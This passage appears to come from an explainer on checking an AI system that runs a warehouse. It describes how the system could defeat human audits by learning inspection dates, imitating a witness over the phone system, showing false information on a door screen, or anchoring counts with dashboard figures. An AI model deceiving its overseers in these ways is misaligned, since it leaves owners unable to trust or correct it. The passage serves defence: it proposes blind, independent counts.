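After 90 days this falls to 5%. The calculation fails if the system learns the dates in advance, for example because the owner puts them in a calendar it can read.

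An AI system can impersonate or mislead the witness without staging anything. If the owner calls the neighbour through the warehouse's telephone system, the owner may hear an imitation of the neighbour. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* mentions a widely reported case in which somebody authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. Even the real neighbour may be misinformed, having read on a screen by the door that the missing crates are in another building.

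People also influence one another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* cites studies in which repeated statements from one source made people think agreement was widespread, and social influence made people more confident without making the group more accurate. A neighbour who has seen "4,000 crates" on the dashboard may stop counting at a plausible number. The owner should therefore ask for the count before mentioning the system's figure, and have two visitors write down their counts before they talk to each other.
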